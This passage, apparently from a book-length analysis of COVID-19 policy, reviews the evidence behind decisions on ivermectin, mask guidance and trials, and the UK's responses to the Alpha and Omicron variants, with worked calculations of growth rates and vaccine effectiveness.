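Ivermectin may have helped some COVID-19 patients by treating strongyloidiasis, a parasitic worm infection, rather than the virus. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* pooled 12 trials and found that the drug's effect on deaths varied with how common strongyloidiasis was in the area. It found no evidence that ivermectin prevented deaths where the infection was rare. Steroids such as dexamethasone can make the infection life-threatening, and ivermectin cures it. If this explains the pattern,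 doctors in affected areas had good reason to treat patients for worms before giving them steroids, but no good reason to use ivermectin as an antiviral.

### "Little to lose"

The best argument for offering ivermectin early did not depend on these studies being reliable. The drug costs very little, and its side effects at normal doses are usually mild. If there was even a small chance that it saved lives, a government with few other options might reasonably have offered it while waiting for trials. Aguirre Chang made essentially this argument when he recommended the drug, saying it carried practically no risk. Supporters later pointed out that excess deaths had fallen in Peru's regions after the drug arrived, but deaths also fall after an epidemic peaks, with or without treatment.

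Chaccour and colleagues gave a good answer to this argument in May 2020, even though they had just started their own trial of ivermectin. They warned that mass use could cause shortages for people with parasites, drive others to veterinary products and give patients a false sense of protection. Side effects from unsupervised use could also undermine established programs against river blindness. These harms would come from distributing the drug widely, so the safety record of a single supervised dose offered little reassurance.

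They also warned that researchers could no longer test ivermectin properly once it became standard care. By October 2020, researchers in Peru were struggling to find trial participants who had not already taken it, so a policy meant as a stopgap until better evidence arrived was delaying that evidence. Peru could have avoided this by offering its early supplies through a randomized trial, as the UK did with hydroxychloroquine.

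### The UK's decision to wait

RAPID C-19, the UK group that appraised COVID-19 treatments, had access to the same literature and faced strong public lobbying. Arthur records that on 14 August 2020 the group agreed to monitor ivermectin "with low interest", and that in October it raised its interest level while it waited for more trials. In January 2021, it decided to wait for meta-analyses, and confirmed this approach five times between March and August. On 19 May 2022, it advised using ivermectin for COVID-19 only in well-conducted trials, because the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for every outcome.

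Nothing in Arthur's account suggests that the group had spotted the copied patients before Lawrence did. Waiting for meta-analyses was also risky, since the one Hill published in July 2021 was badly wrong. The group avoided a mistake because it required strong evidence of benefit and did not accept a growing number of small, positive studies instead. It could also keep a drug under review indefinitely, so it never had to choose between endorsing ivermectin and dismissing it.

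Testing the drug took much longer. PRINCIPLE did not begin giving patients ivermectin until June 2021, more than a year after Peru had adopted it, and published its results only in 2024. If the drug had worked as well as Elgazzar claimed, many people could have died because of that delay, however carefully RAPID C-19 read the evidence.

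## Masks: guidance that changed while the evidence stayed mixed

Large trials eventually showed roughly how dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin affected COVID-19 patients. Nobody got as clear an answer about masks in everyday life, although health agencies changed their advice several times.

| Date | Advice | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | WHO and CDC: masks only for sick people and those caring for them | No evidence that healthy people benefited |
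| 3 April 2020 | CDC: cloth face coverings in public where distancing is difficult | Seven studies of infection without symptoms or undetected spread |
| 5 June 2020 | WHO: governments should encourage masks in certain settings | Similar studies, plus observational evidence on masks |
| 13 May 2021 | CDC: fully vaccinated people can stop wearing masks in most places | Studies of how well vaccines worked |
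| 27 July 2021 | CDC: vaccinated people should wear masks indoors where the virus is spreading widely | Unpublished outbreak data, a few early studies and a preprint |

### April 2020: evidence about infection, not masks

At the end of February 2020, US Surgeon General Jerome Adams told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks were not effective in protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. Hospitals were running short, which was a good reason to discourage panic buying. But no trial had shown that masks failed against the new virus, and Adams concluded from a lack of evidence that they did not work.

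The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* listed seven recent studies, five published in journals and two in the agency's own MMWR, so the CDC was not relying on preprints. The studies described people who carried or passed on the virus without symptoms, or estimated how many infections had gone undetected, but none tested masks.

The weakest of these studies was probably a January letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which reported that a visitor from Shanghai had infected a colleague in Germany before she felt ill. The researchers had not spoken to her before the letter was published. German health officials later did so and learned that she had had mild symptoms during her visit. The other studies still supported the claim that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

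If people can spread the virus without knowing they are ill, advising only sick people to wear masks will miss many of those who are infectious. That was a good reason to abandon the old advice, but the new advice would help only if homemade masks blocked enough virus and people wore them properly. The seven studies addressed neither question. A later version of the CDC's advice cited "emerging evidence" from clinical and laboratory studies that cloth coverings reduced the spray of droplets. This was some of the missing evidence, but a laboratory test cannot show how many infections a policy will prevent.

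The WHO waited two more months and was more open about what it did not know. Its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) acknowledged that no "high quality or direct scientific evidence" yet supported widespread masking of healthy people. Randomized trials in American university residences had found that masks might reduce flu-like illness, but not laboratory-confirmed flu. A meta-analysis of observational studies had linked cotton masks to fewer infections, but those masks had 12 to 16 layers. Ordinary fabrics filtered between 0.7% and 60% of particles.

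The WHO changed its advice anyway, citing transmission by people without symptoms, observational evidence from several countries, people's preferences and the difficulty of keeping a distance in crowded places. It also listed possible harms, including a false sense of security, and encouraged countries that adopted masks to run good studies of whether masks worked.

### July 2021: a decision before the data

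According to Good Morning America, CDC director Rochelle Walensky justified relaxing the mask advice in May 2021 with new evidence on how well the vaccines worked in ordinary use and against variants, and whether they prevented transmission. By mid-July, the much more contagious Delta variant accounted for 82.2% of US cases.

On 27 July, Walensky announced that vaccinated people should again wear masks in indoor public places, but only in counties with substantial or high transmission. Two days later, about two-thirds of US counties met that criterion, according to *A Guide to the CDC’s Updated Mask Recommendations* (2021), by the fact-checking project SciCheck.

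Walensky told reporters that vaccinated people who caught Delta carried about as much virus as unvaccinated people. Rev's *CDC Updated Mask Guidelines Press Conference Transcript July 27* (2021) records a CNN reporter asking how many vaccinated people had been found spreading the virus. Walensky described outbreak investigations but gave no number. Another reporter asked whether anyone had modelled how much masking would be needed to bring cases down, and she did not know of a specific model.

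She also suggested that if a vaccine was 90% to 95% effective, between one in 20 and one in 10 contacts could lead to infection in a vaccinated person. That confuses relative with absolute risk. If an unvaccinated person had a 10% chance of catching the virus from a contact, the vaccine would reduce that chance to between 0.5% and 1%, or at most one in 100.

In its updated summary of the science, the CDC cited a study from Houston and studies from India, one of them a preprint, and added that unpublished data agreed with them. Critics focused on the preprint. CEI's *Hasty About-Face Distorts Delta Force*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, criticized the preprint for covering breakthrough infections in only 100 Indian health workers. Fox News reported that Republicans also complained that it was not peer reviewed and concerned a vaccine made in India. The preprint was probably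 an early version of *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.617.2 Delta variant replication and immune evasion* (Mlcochova, Kemp and colleagues, 2021), which *Nature* published that September. But the more important evidence came from an American outbreak, and nobody outside the investigation could yet examine that data.

### Provincetown

The outbreak followed crowded events in Provincetown, a Massachusetts beach resort, in the first half of July. The CDC published the data on 30 July. *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections* (Brown, Vostok and colleagues, 2021) reported 469 cases among Massachusetts residents, 346 (74%) of them in fully vaccinated people. Five people went to hospital, four of them vaccinated, and nobody died.

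The finding about similar amounts of virus came from cycle threshold (Ct) values. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles, and the Ct value is the number of cycles needed to detect it, so a lower value suggests more virus. The median was 22.77 for 127 vaccinated patients and 21.54 for 84 others. If each cycle exactly doubled the material, the second group would have had about 2.3 times as much (2^1.23). The difference was not statistically significant, and the test was not designed to measure the amount of virus. The second group also included partly vaccinated people and people whose status was unknown, as well as the unvaccinated.

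A Ct value is measured at one moment and cannot distinguish infectious virus from harmless fragments. Relias Media's *Game Changer* quotes another study in which vaccinated and unvaccinated patients had similar Ct values at diagnosis, but the virus then declined faster in the vaccinated patients. Vaccinated people could therefore be infectious for less time, even if they started with as much virus.

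Walensky (2021), in *Statement from CDC Director Rochelle P. Walensky, MD, MPH on Today's MMWR*, called the finding "pivotal" and said the agency had received and reviewed the unpublished data quickly. The agency had understandable reasons for deciding before it published the data. The investigators were still counting cases on 26 July, MMWR articles must clear internal CDC review, and some schools were due to open the following week. But the agency could still have posted a page of case counts and test values on 27 July, marked as preliminary.

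Instead, the public first saw some of the evidence through a leak. On 29 July, the Washington Post reported on internal CDC slides, one of which described Delta as being as transmissible as chickenpox. SciCheck later noted that this was an exaggeration, because in a population without immunity a person with Delta would infect six or seven others on average, compared with nine or ten for chickenpox. The CDC said it would publish other surveillance data "in the coming weeks".

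### Why 74% does not measure vaccine failure

The share of cases in vaccinated people depends on how many of the people exposed were vaccinated, as well as on how well the vaccine works. If everyone in a town were vaccinated, every case would be in a vaccinated person, however well the vaccine worked. Some readers still took the high share in this outbreak as a sign that the vaccines had failed. Infection Control Today quoted one commentator as saying that the vaccine appeared to have had "little efficacy" against infection in the outbreak.

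Suppose 10,000 people attend a festival and 9,000 of them are vaccinated. If 10% of the unvaccinated catch the virus, that makes 100 cases. If the vaccine prevents 70% of infections, 3% of the vaccinated catch it, which adds 270 cases. Vaccinated people then make up 73% of the 370 cases, although their risk is less than a third of everyone else's.

The calculation can also run backwards. If *c* is the share of people at the events who were vaccinated, and everyone had the same exposure, then:

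effectiveness = 1 − (346 ÷ 123) ÷ (*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here 123 is the number of cases in people not known to be fully vaccinated.

| Assumed share vaccinated | Implied effectiveness against infection |
|---|---|
| 69% (eligible Massachusetts residents) | −26% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 85% |

The Provincetown data are compatible with almost any conclusion about the vaccines, because nobody knew what share of those attending were vaccinated. The cases were mostly adult men, so the statewide vaccination rate was a poor guide to that share. Vaccinated people may also have been more willing to go into packed bars, which the CDC had said they could do without masks. Brown and colleagues warned that their data could not support conclusions about vaccine effectiveness, but they still put the 74% figure near the top of their summary.

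The CDC's narrower claim, that vaccinated people could pass Delta on, held up. *Transmission from vaccinated individuals in a large SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant outbreak* (Siddle, Krasilnikova and colleagues, 2022) compared virus genomes from 467 people, combined them with contact tracing, and found several likely transmissions between vaccinated people. *Infection and Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 B.1.617.2 Lineage (Delta Variant)* found similar evidence in Tompkins County, New York, including in a group of eight vaccinated friends. Siddle and colleagues also estimated that descendants of the main Provincetown cluster made up less than 0.08% of Delta genomes sequenced nationally over the following two months, and suggested high vaccination rates as one reason. Neither study measured how often vaccinated people infected others across the country, or how many infections masks would prevent.

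### The Danish and Bangladeshi trials

Two teams ran randomized trials of masks in the community. Henning Bundgaard's team randomized individuals in Denmark in April and May 2020, when few Danes wore masks. Jason Abaluck's team randomized whole villages in Bangladesh between November 2020 and April 2021.

| | Denmark | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,862 who completed the trial | 342,183 adults in 600 villages |
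| Intervention | Surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home for a month | Free cloth or surgical masks and eight weeks of promotion |
| Outcome | Infection, mostly found by antibody tests | Symptoms plus a positive antibody test |
| Mask group | 1.8% | 0.68% |
| Comparison group | 2.1% | 0.76% |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.54 to 1.23) | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |

The Danish result is compatible with anything from masks nearly halving the wearer's risk to increasing it by about a fifth. The team designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction. With a 2% risk of infection, a trial needs roughly 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%, and about 73,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall to 1.8%. Fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn masks exactly as advised. The trial also could not test whether masks protected other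 people, which had been the CDC's main reason for recommending them.

Participants in the Danish mask trial finished in early June 2020, but a journal did not publish the results until November. The team posted no preprint, so for five months governments wrote mask rules without the results of the only trial of masks against COVID-19. Those results would probably not have changed many of the rules, but they could have made officials more careful about what they claimed.

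In Bangladesh, promotion increased mask wearing from about 13% to 42%. The trial therefore measured the effect of persuading three more people in ten to wear masks, not of everyone wearing one. The benefit was clearer in villages that received surgical masks, where the ratio was 0.89 (0.78 to 1.00). For cloth masks, the kind the CDC had recommended, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether they helped. The team released its paper in September 2021, and *Science* published it that December with much the same main result.

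Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht then reanalysed the trial's public data. They counted 1,086 people with symptoms and antibodies in the mask villages and 1,106 in the comparison villages, a difference of only 20. The rate was lower in the mask villages mainly because the trial had enrolled about 9% more people there. Villages were supposed to be similar in size, and the staff who enrolled households could know which group a village was in. If staff tried harder to enrol people in the mask villages, they could have added healthy people and lowered the rate without preventing any infections.

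This criticism weakens the trial considerably, because the imbalance is about as large as the claimed effect, but it doesn't show that masks failed. Villagers also knew whether they had received masks, which could have affected who reported symptoms, and only about 40% of those with symptoms gave blood. At most, the trial supports a modest benefit from surgical masks, with real doubt about whether there was any.

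### The Arizona schools study

For schools, US officials relied on weaker evidence. In September 2021, the MMWR published a study by Megan Jehn and colleagues of 999 schools in two Arizona counties. Outbreaks occurred in 16 of the 210 schools that required masks from the start of term (7.6%) and in 113 of the 480 with no requirement (23.5%). After adjustment for factors such as school size and local case rates, the odds of an outbreak were 3.5 times as high without a requirement (95% interval, 1.8 to 6.9). Walensky repeatedly cited the figure in public.

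The study was observational, and it did not adjust for vaccination rates among staff and pupils. In December, the journalist David Zweig reported in *The Atlantic* that several outside scientists thought it unreliable. One objection was that schools had opened on different dates, so some had more time than others to record an outbreak. Of the 309 schools that introduced masks later, 20.1% had outbreaks, a share nearly as high as at schools that never introduced them. However, some may have introduced masks because of an outbreak.

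The authors and the CDC stood by the work, but officials should have been suspicious of an effect far larger than any found in the Danish or Bangladeshi trials.

### The Cochrane dispute

In January 2023, Cochrane published an updated review of physical measures against respiratory viruses, led by Tom Jefferson. The review pooled trials of surgical masks, mostly in the community, and found a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) for flu-like or COVID-like illness and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed infection. It concluded that masks in the community "probably" made little or no difference. Jefferson went further in an interview, saying there was no evidence they made any difference, and newspaper columnists declared that mask mandates had done nothing.

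In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading reading of the review. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

Her description fits the figures better. The interval for confirmed infection runs from a 28% reduction to a 42% increase, and most of the trials predated COVID-19. Many participants did not wear masks consistently when asked to, so a trial of promoting masks can show no benefit even if a mask protects the person wearing it. Defenders of the review fairly replied that governments can only promote or require masks, so poor compliance is part of a policy's effect. The Cochrane authors and their editor were both describing peer-reviewed evidence, and peer review did not settle how to interpret it.

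### Precaution and its limits

In April 2020, Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, and her colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that governments should encourage masks without waiting for trials. The virus was spreading fast, cloth masks cost almost nothing, and even partial protection could save many lives. This was a good argument for the CDC's first recommendation, which was voluntary and reserved medical masks for hospitals. Cloth masks did not carry the risks of ivermectin, whose supporters also argued that there was little to lose. The drug could poison people, and demand for it could use up supplies that other patients needed.

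Precaution did not justify the certainty with which officials later spoke about masks. In September 2020, CDC director Robert Redfield told a Senate committee that a mask was "more guaranteed" to protect him than a vaccine. In November 2021, his successor, Rochelle Walensky, wrote that masks could reduce the chance of infection by more than 80%. Neither community trial supported a reduction close to that large. Officials may have feared that admitting doubt would discourage people from wearing masks, but the WHO had recommended masks while saying plainly that direct evidence was missing.

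The argument for acting before a trial also weakened as time passed without one, and it was much weaker in autumn 2021, when many American schools required children to wear masks all day, than in April 2020. No US or UK agency ran a large community trial, although officials could have randomized which towns received free masks first, or which schools required masks a few weeks before the others. Such trials would have needed many people, and infections crossing between neighboring towns would have blurred the results. But the Bangladeshi team recruited 600 villages during the pandemic, and in early 2023 Norwegian researchers needed only two weeks of follow-up to compare 4,647 adults. In the Norwegian trial, 8.9% of those asked to wear surgical masks in public self-reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2% of the others, but the trial found no clear effect on COVID-19 itself.

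## The Alpha and Omicron variants: restrictions decided on early estimates

Health agencies argued about masks for years without a clear answer from trials, but in December 2020 British scientists took only about two weeks to agree that a new coronavirus variant, later called Alpha, was spreading faster than other variants. Ministers imposed new restrictions before the scientists had fully agreed. A year later, when Omicron arrived, ministers in England saw much more alarming figures but chose not to add to the restrictions they had just introduced.

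### From Kent to Tier 4

Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, found Alpha while investigating why cases in Kent had kept rising during the November lockdown. Horby, as NERVTAG's chair, dated the discovery to 8 December in evidence for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). PHE took its findings to NERVTAG three days later.

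At that meeting, NERVTAG (2020) heard that viruses with one of the variant's mutations had a weekly growth rate 60% higher than that of other viruses in the region. But genetic sequencing ran two to three weeks behind testing, and the sequenced samples were not randomly chosen. The group saw no evidence, "apart from the rapid spread", that the variant was more transmissible. It still urged the health department to consider tighter controls in the affected areas.

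SAGE discussed the variant on 17 December. According to the *SAGE 73 minutes* (2021), there were signs that it was spreading more quickly, but the extent of any increase in transmissibility was "not yet known". SAGE asked NERVTAG to look at the variant again the next day.

On the morning of 18 December, NERVTAG (2020) reviewed four analyses. Genome sequences suggested a growth rate 71% higher than that of other variants (95% confidence interval, 67% to 75%). R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was 0.39 to 0.93 higher in areas with more of the variant. PCR tests detected the variant about two cycles sooner, which implies roughly four times as much viral material. The sequencing data also pointed to higher viral loads. NERVTAG concluded with moderate confidence that the variant was substantially more transmissible. It had too little data to say whether the variant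 caused worse disease or evaded immunity.

Ministers met at 8.30 that evening. Vallance told them that three methods showed "with a good deal of confidence" that the variant transmitted more readily (Covid-19 Operations Committee, 2020), which was stronger than NERVTAG's wording. Whitty was more careful, saying that the rise in cases and admissions was unarguable and there was hard data on the variant's share of cases, but the modelling was less certain and its numbers could change. Some present doubted that closing shops and gyms would reduce R much. The committee put off the decision overnight, but Johnson said the government would justify any changes by telling the public that the variant was 70% more contagious.

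Johnson announced a new Tier 4 the next day in his *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). The rules were to take effect the following morning and be reviewed on 30 December. They covered London and much of the South East and East of England, and were similar to the November lockdown rules, requiring people to stay at home and non-essential shops to close. The government also withdrew permission for households in Tier 4 to meet indoors at Christmas. In a letter to MPs, 10 Downing Street (2020) attributed its concern to NERVTAG's "early analysis" and said there was no evidence that the variant caused more severe illness.

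The scientists became more confident over the next three days. A joint meeting of NERVTAG and SPI-M raised its confidence to high on 21 December. On 22 December, after five groups had analyzed the data, SPI-M called the finding almost certain. That same day, SAGE recorded high confidence in the *SAGE 74 minutes* (2020), but said the cause of the faster spread was still unclear. Horby told MPs that moderate confidence meant a probability of 50% to 75%, high meant 75% or more, and almost certain meant above 90%.

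On 22 December, the government also published the advice behind its decision, NERVTAG's *Meeting on SARS-CoV-2 variant under investigation VUI-202012/01, 18 December 2020* (2020). The first modelling preprint from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) appeared on 26 December, a week after the decision, but John Edmunds, one of its authors, had attended both NERVTAG meetings.

### Calculating the variant's advantage

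A flaw in a common PCR test helped scientists track Alpha. The test targeted three of the virus's genes, and a deletion in Alpha's spike gene made that part of the test fail while the other two still came back positive. Laboratories could therefore count probable Alpha cases without waiting for sequencing. Other variants could carry the same deletion, but by the end of 2020 nearly all such failures in England came from Alpha.

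Suppose Alpha cases grow at a daily rate of *r*₁ and all other cases at *r*₂. The ratio of Alpha to other cases then changes as:

ratio on day *t* = starting ratio × e^(Δ*r* × *t*), where Δ*r* = *r*₁ − *r*₂

If the ratio doubles every week, Δ*r* is ln 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.099 a day. To compare the variants' R values, modellers also need the generation time *T*, the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If *T* is the same for Alpha and the other variants, Alpha's R divided by the other variants' R is roughly e^(Δ*r* × *T*). With a generation time of 5.5 days, that gives e^0.545, so Alpha's R is about 1.7 times as high.

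The result depends heavily on the generation time, *T*. With 3.6 days, another value that the LSHTM team used, the same weekly doubling gives an R only 1.4 times as high. For the same reason, "71% higher growth" does not automatically mean "70% more contagious". NERVTAG's minutes did not give the period the growth rate covered or the generation time underlying it. Even a later journal article, *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark*, described NERVTAG's figure as a 71% increase in transmissibility.

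Comparing variants within the same place and week rules out many other explanations for Alpha's growth. If people in Kent ignored the rules, all the variants there should have spread faster. Neil Ferguson told MPs that in many places Alpha had increased in the same week that the other variants declined, and that the opposite pattern was much rarer. Extra testing could not easily explain the growth either. If people with Alpha were twice as likely to get a test, the measured ratio of Alpha cases to other cases would be twice as high from the start, but it would not keep rising.

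### What else could have produced the pattern

A variant can become common by luck if it arrives where people are mixing more, which scientists call a founder effect. NERVTAG took this possibility seriously because an earlier variant had spread through Britain in the summer, probably with help from returning holidaymakers. In the LSHTM preprint, *Estimated transmissibility and severity of novel SARS-CoV-2 Variant of Concern 202012/01*, Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2020) checked phone mobility data and surveys of social contact. They found no sign that people in the worst-affected areas were mixing more than people elsewhere.

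The biological reason for Alpha's faster spread was harder to establish. Alpha might have been more infectious at each contact, but it could also have infected people who were already immune, spread more easily among children, or had a shorter generation time. The last possibility mattered for policy because a variant with a shorter generation time can grow faster without a higher R, and would be easier to control. The preprint compared a separate model for each explanation, and greater infectiousness matched the data best. A shorter generation time fitted badly because it makes a variant die out faster when R is below 1, so the model predicted that Alpha's share of cases would fall during lockdown.

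The journal version, *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* (Davies, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), added a fifth explanation, a longer infectious period, which also fitted well. Davies and colleagues could not identify one mechanism that explained the spread in every region. Ministers could see that cases would rise without knowing the mechanism, but the mechanism affected which measures would work best.

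Human behavior still played some part. In *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence*, Kraemer and colleagues combined more than 17,000 virus genomes with mobile phone data and found that the timing of lockdowns and travel out of the London area shaped how Alpha spread across the country. Some of Alpha's early success therefore came from where and when it emerged.

### How the early estimates held up

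The best independent check came from Danish households, where researchers could count infections instead of inferring R from growth. *Increased transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 by age and viral load* compared 808 households whose first case had Alpha with 4,433 whose first case had another variant. In the Alpha households, 38% of the other members were infected, compared with 27% in the rest.

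| Estimate | Alpha's advantage | Journal review? |
|---|---|---|
| NERVTAG, 18 December 2020 | Growth rate 71% higher (67% to 75%) | No |
| Ferguson to MPs, 23 December | R about 50% higher | No |
| LSHTM preprint, 26 December | 56% more transmissible (50% to 74%) | No |
| LSHTM journal article, March 2021 | R 43% to 90% higher, depending on the model | Yes |
| Danish household study | 1.5 to 1.7 times as transmissible | Yes |

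NERVTAG was right that Alpha was more transmissible and roughly right about how much. It may have erred in reporting an interval only eight percentage points wide, which accounted for chance within one analysis but not for the choice of model. The reviewed paper's estimate was much less precise because it compared several models. Johnson's public statement on 19 December that the variant "may be up to 70%" more transmissible reflected this uncertainty better than the figure he had used with ministers.

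The government released a second unreviewed finding on 22 January 2021, when Johnson said there was some evidence that Alpha was also deadlier. NERVTAG had called this a "realistic possibility", which on the government's standard scale means a probability of 40% to 50%. Vallance said that of 1,000 infected men in their sixties, about 10 would be expected to die with the older variants and perhaps 13 or 14 with Alpha, but he stressed that the numbers were uncertain.

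That March, two peer-reviewed studies supported the warning. One, in the *BMJ*, matched about 55,000 people who probably had Alpha with the same number who had other variants. In the Alpha group 227 people died, compared with 141 in the other group. The study estimated that Alpha raised the risk of death by 64% (confidence interval 32% to 104%). The other study, in *Nature*, estimated a 61% increase. Both estimates suggest that the January illustration was, if anything, too low.

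The LSHTM article on transmissibility, published in *Science* the same month, reported no clear change in severity. It used data only up to 24 December, too early to capture most deaths from Alpha infections in that period, and it cautioned against relying on that result. An official who trusted only journal articles could therefore have had a less accurate picture of Alpha in March than NERVTAG had given ministers in January.

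### Why agreement came quickly, and whether ministers acted too soon

Scientists agreed about Alpha quickly partly because they had several kinds of data. The UK's genomics consortium sequenced about 10% of positive samples, community laboratories reported spike-gene failures, and the Office for National Statistics tested a random sample of households whether or not anyone felt ill. The random survey was especially useful because an increase in people seeking tests could not distort it. The five groups that reported to SPI-M did their own analyses, though some used the same data.

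New data also arrived every day, so NERVTAG could report a judgment with moderate confidence on Friday and expect a better one by Monday. Its stated level of confidence showed readers how much the evidence had changed.

In the committee hearing, the chair asked about a former newspaper editor's claim that Johnson had exaggerated the variant's transmissibility to justify cancelling Christmas late, and Horby rejected it. Alpha was also not the only reason to act on 19 December. Cases in London had doubled in a week to almost 450 per 100,000 people, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told colleagues that hospitals in Kent, Essex and east London were already at risk of being overwhelmed. If NERVTAG had been wrong, families would have lost Christmas together and shops would have lost trade, in places that probably needed tighter rules anyway. If it was right and ministers had waited two weeks,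 two more weekly doublings would have quadrupled London's cases.

But Tier 4 was probably too weak. Three days after the announcement, SAGE said that measures like November's were highly unlikely to keep R below 1 with schools open. The government began a third national lockdown in England on 5 January, this time with schools closed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later called a more transmissible variant "entirely foreseeable" and criticized all four governments for acting only when infections had reached critical levels. Scientists probably could not have identified Alpha much sooner, given the delay in sequencing, but ministers could have tightened the rules in response to rising cases without knowing the cause.

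### Omicron: clear growth, unclear severity

South African scientists reported Omicron in late November 2021. On 2 December, Juliet Pulliam and her colleagues posted a preprint on medRxiv that used the country's routine test records to compare first infections with repeat infections. They estimated that the risk of reinfection, relative to first infection, was about 2.4 times as high in November as in the first wave. They had monitored reinfections since before Omicron appeared and had found no such rise with Beta or Delta, which made the warning more credible. But they did not know who had been vaccinated and could not say whether Omicron made people less ill. In March 2022, *Science* published a version with more data that reached the same conclusion about immune escape.

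The UK government announced its "Plan B" for England on 8 December. It asked people to work from home if they could, and it required masks in more indoor places and proof of vaccination or a negative test at nightclubs and large events. According to the minutes of a ministers' discussion, Johnson said that the government needed to know more but seemed to have "little option" other than Plan B.

Omicron also caused the spike-gene test to fail, so scientists could track it almost immediately. A government briefing in mid-December reported the failure in 54% of classifiable cases in England and 81% in London. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) estimated that Omicron was growing at a rate of about 0.4 per day, which meant that cases doubled roughly every two days.

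The assumed generation time mattered even more for Omicron than it had for Alpha. If Delta cases were roughly level, a growth advantage of 0.4 a day and a generation time of 5.5 days would make Omicron's R about nine times Delta's. With a generation time of three days, Omicron's R would be only about 3.3 times as high. SPI-M-O's groups assumed at first that the two variants had the same generation time, but said that nobody knew whether they did. SPI-M-O later reported growing evidence that Omicron's was shorter.

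The growth rate also could not show how much of Omicron's advantage came from immune escape. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) gave the two main modelling teams' different explanations of the same data. Warwick assumed that Omicron was two to four times as transmissible as Delta, and that past infection with Delta gave 90% protection against Omicron. In its updated scenarios, LSHTM assumed that Omicron was between 40% and 105% more transmissible and that past infection gave between 24% and 44% protection. Both models fitted the observed growth, so the teams' agreement on how fast Omicron was spreading was little help in predicting how many people would end up in hospital.

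### The scenarios and the decision not to lock down

SPI-M-O summarized what might happen in England if the government kept Plan B or returned to earlier restrictions. "Step 2" meant rules like those of April 2021, when pubs could serve people only outdoors. "Step 1" was close to a lockdown. The last column gives approximate official figures for what happened under Plan B.

| Daily peak in England | Plan B | Step 2 | Step 1, while in force | Actual |
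|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 3,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 1,500 to 5,000 | A little over 2,000 |
| Deaths | 600 to 6,000 | 500 to 3,000 | 200 to 2,000 | Under 300 |

According to the statement, the scenarios were "not forecasts or predictions". On 19 December, SPI-M-O's chairs added that they could not say which scenario was most likely, and that ministers would have to decide while the uncertainty remained. The Cabinet met the next day and decided against new restrictions for England before Christmas. A week later, the government also ruled them out for the period before New Year, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules.

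Evidence on severity arrived that week. By 23 December, SPI-M-O had early studies from South Africa, Scotland and Imperial, none of which a journal had reviewed. The South African team estimated that the odds of hospital admission were about 80% lower than with other variants. The Scottish team found that about two-thirds fewer people went to hospital than it would have expected with Delta, and Imperial estimated that the risk of an overnight stay was 40% to 45% lower. SPI-M-O pointed out that a 20% reduction would leave four times as many people in hospital as an 80% reduction.

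The fiercest criticism of the scenarios came from journalists. In *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, Nelson suggested that SAGE had discarded real evidence from South Africa that Omicron was mild. Medley replied that the modellers had made sure the people they advised understood the scenarios. He had also told Nelson in December 2021 that decision-makers were mainly interested in situations that required a decision, which helps explain why the group did not emphasize mild outcomes.

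Modellers did consider milder disease, contrary to the claim that they ignored it. Warwick tested severity as low as 10% of Delta's, and the published summary already drew on its runs at 20% and 50%. In *Omicron scenarios*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) complained of "substantial confusion" about LSHTM's assumption that Omicron was as severe as Delta, which applied only to people with no immunity. Because Omicron infected many people who had some protection, the average infection in LSHTM's model was less severe than with Delta.

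The modellers' defense that scenarios are not forecasts is only partly convincing. It holds for Imperial's figure of 510,000 deaths, because no government let the epidemic run unchecked. But England did keep Plan B, and even the lowest figures in the Plan B scenario were too high. The models assumed that people would not voluntarily become more cautious, although SPI-M-O had warned that such caution could make a big difference. The generation time may also have contributed, since a shorter one implies a lower R and so a smaller wave.

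SPI-M-O's one real forecast was much better. The group said England was highly likely to have between 1,000 and 2,000 daily hospital admissions by the end of the year, and the actual number was close to the top of that range. Modellers could estimate the next two weeks fairly well because many of the people who would need a bed were already infected.

The low peak does not prove that leaving the rules unchanged was safe. Independent SAGE's *Covid Protection and Support Strategy* (2022), from a group of scientists who often criticized the government, noted that one in 15 people in England had COVID-19 in the last week of 2021 and argued that limits on social contact in December could have helped. The official inquiry counted more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, and said the consequences would have been "disastrous" if the vaccines had worked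 less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

When the Cabinet met on 20 December, it lacked most of the evidence that later made its decision look sensible. SPI-M-O had expected good data on severity to take four to six weeks, and at Omicron's early growth rate, a week's delay could have meant 16 times as many infections. But growth slowed, and the first useful severity studies appeared within days. Ministers were right that waiting for better evidence had some value, but they were lucky that the evidence came so soon.

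## Vaccine dose intervals and boosters: decisions that went beyond the trials

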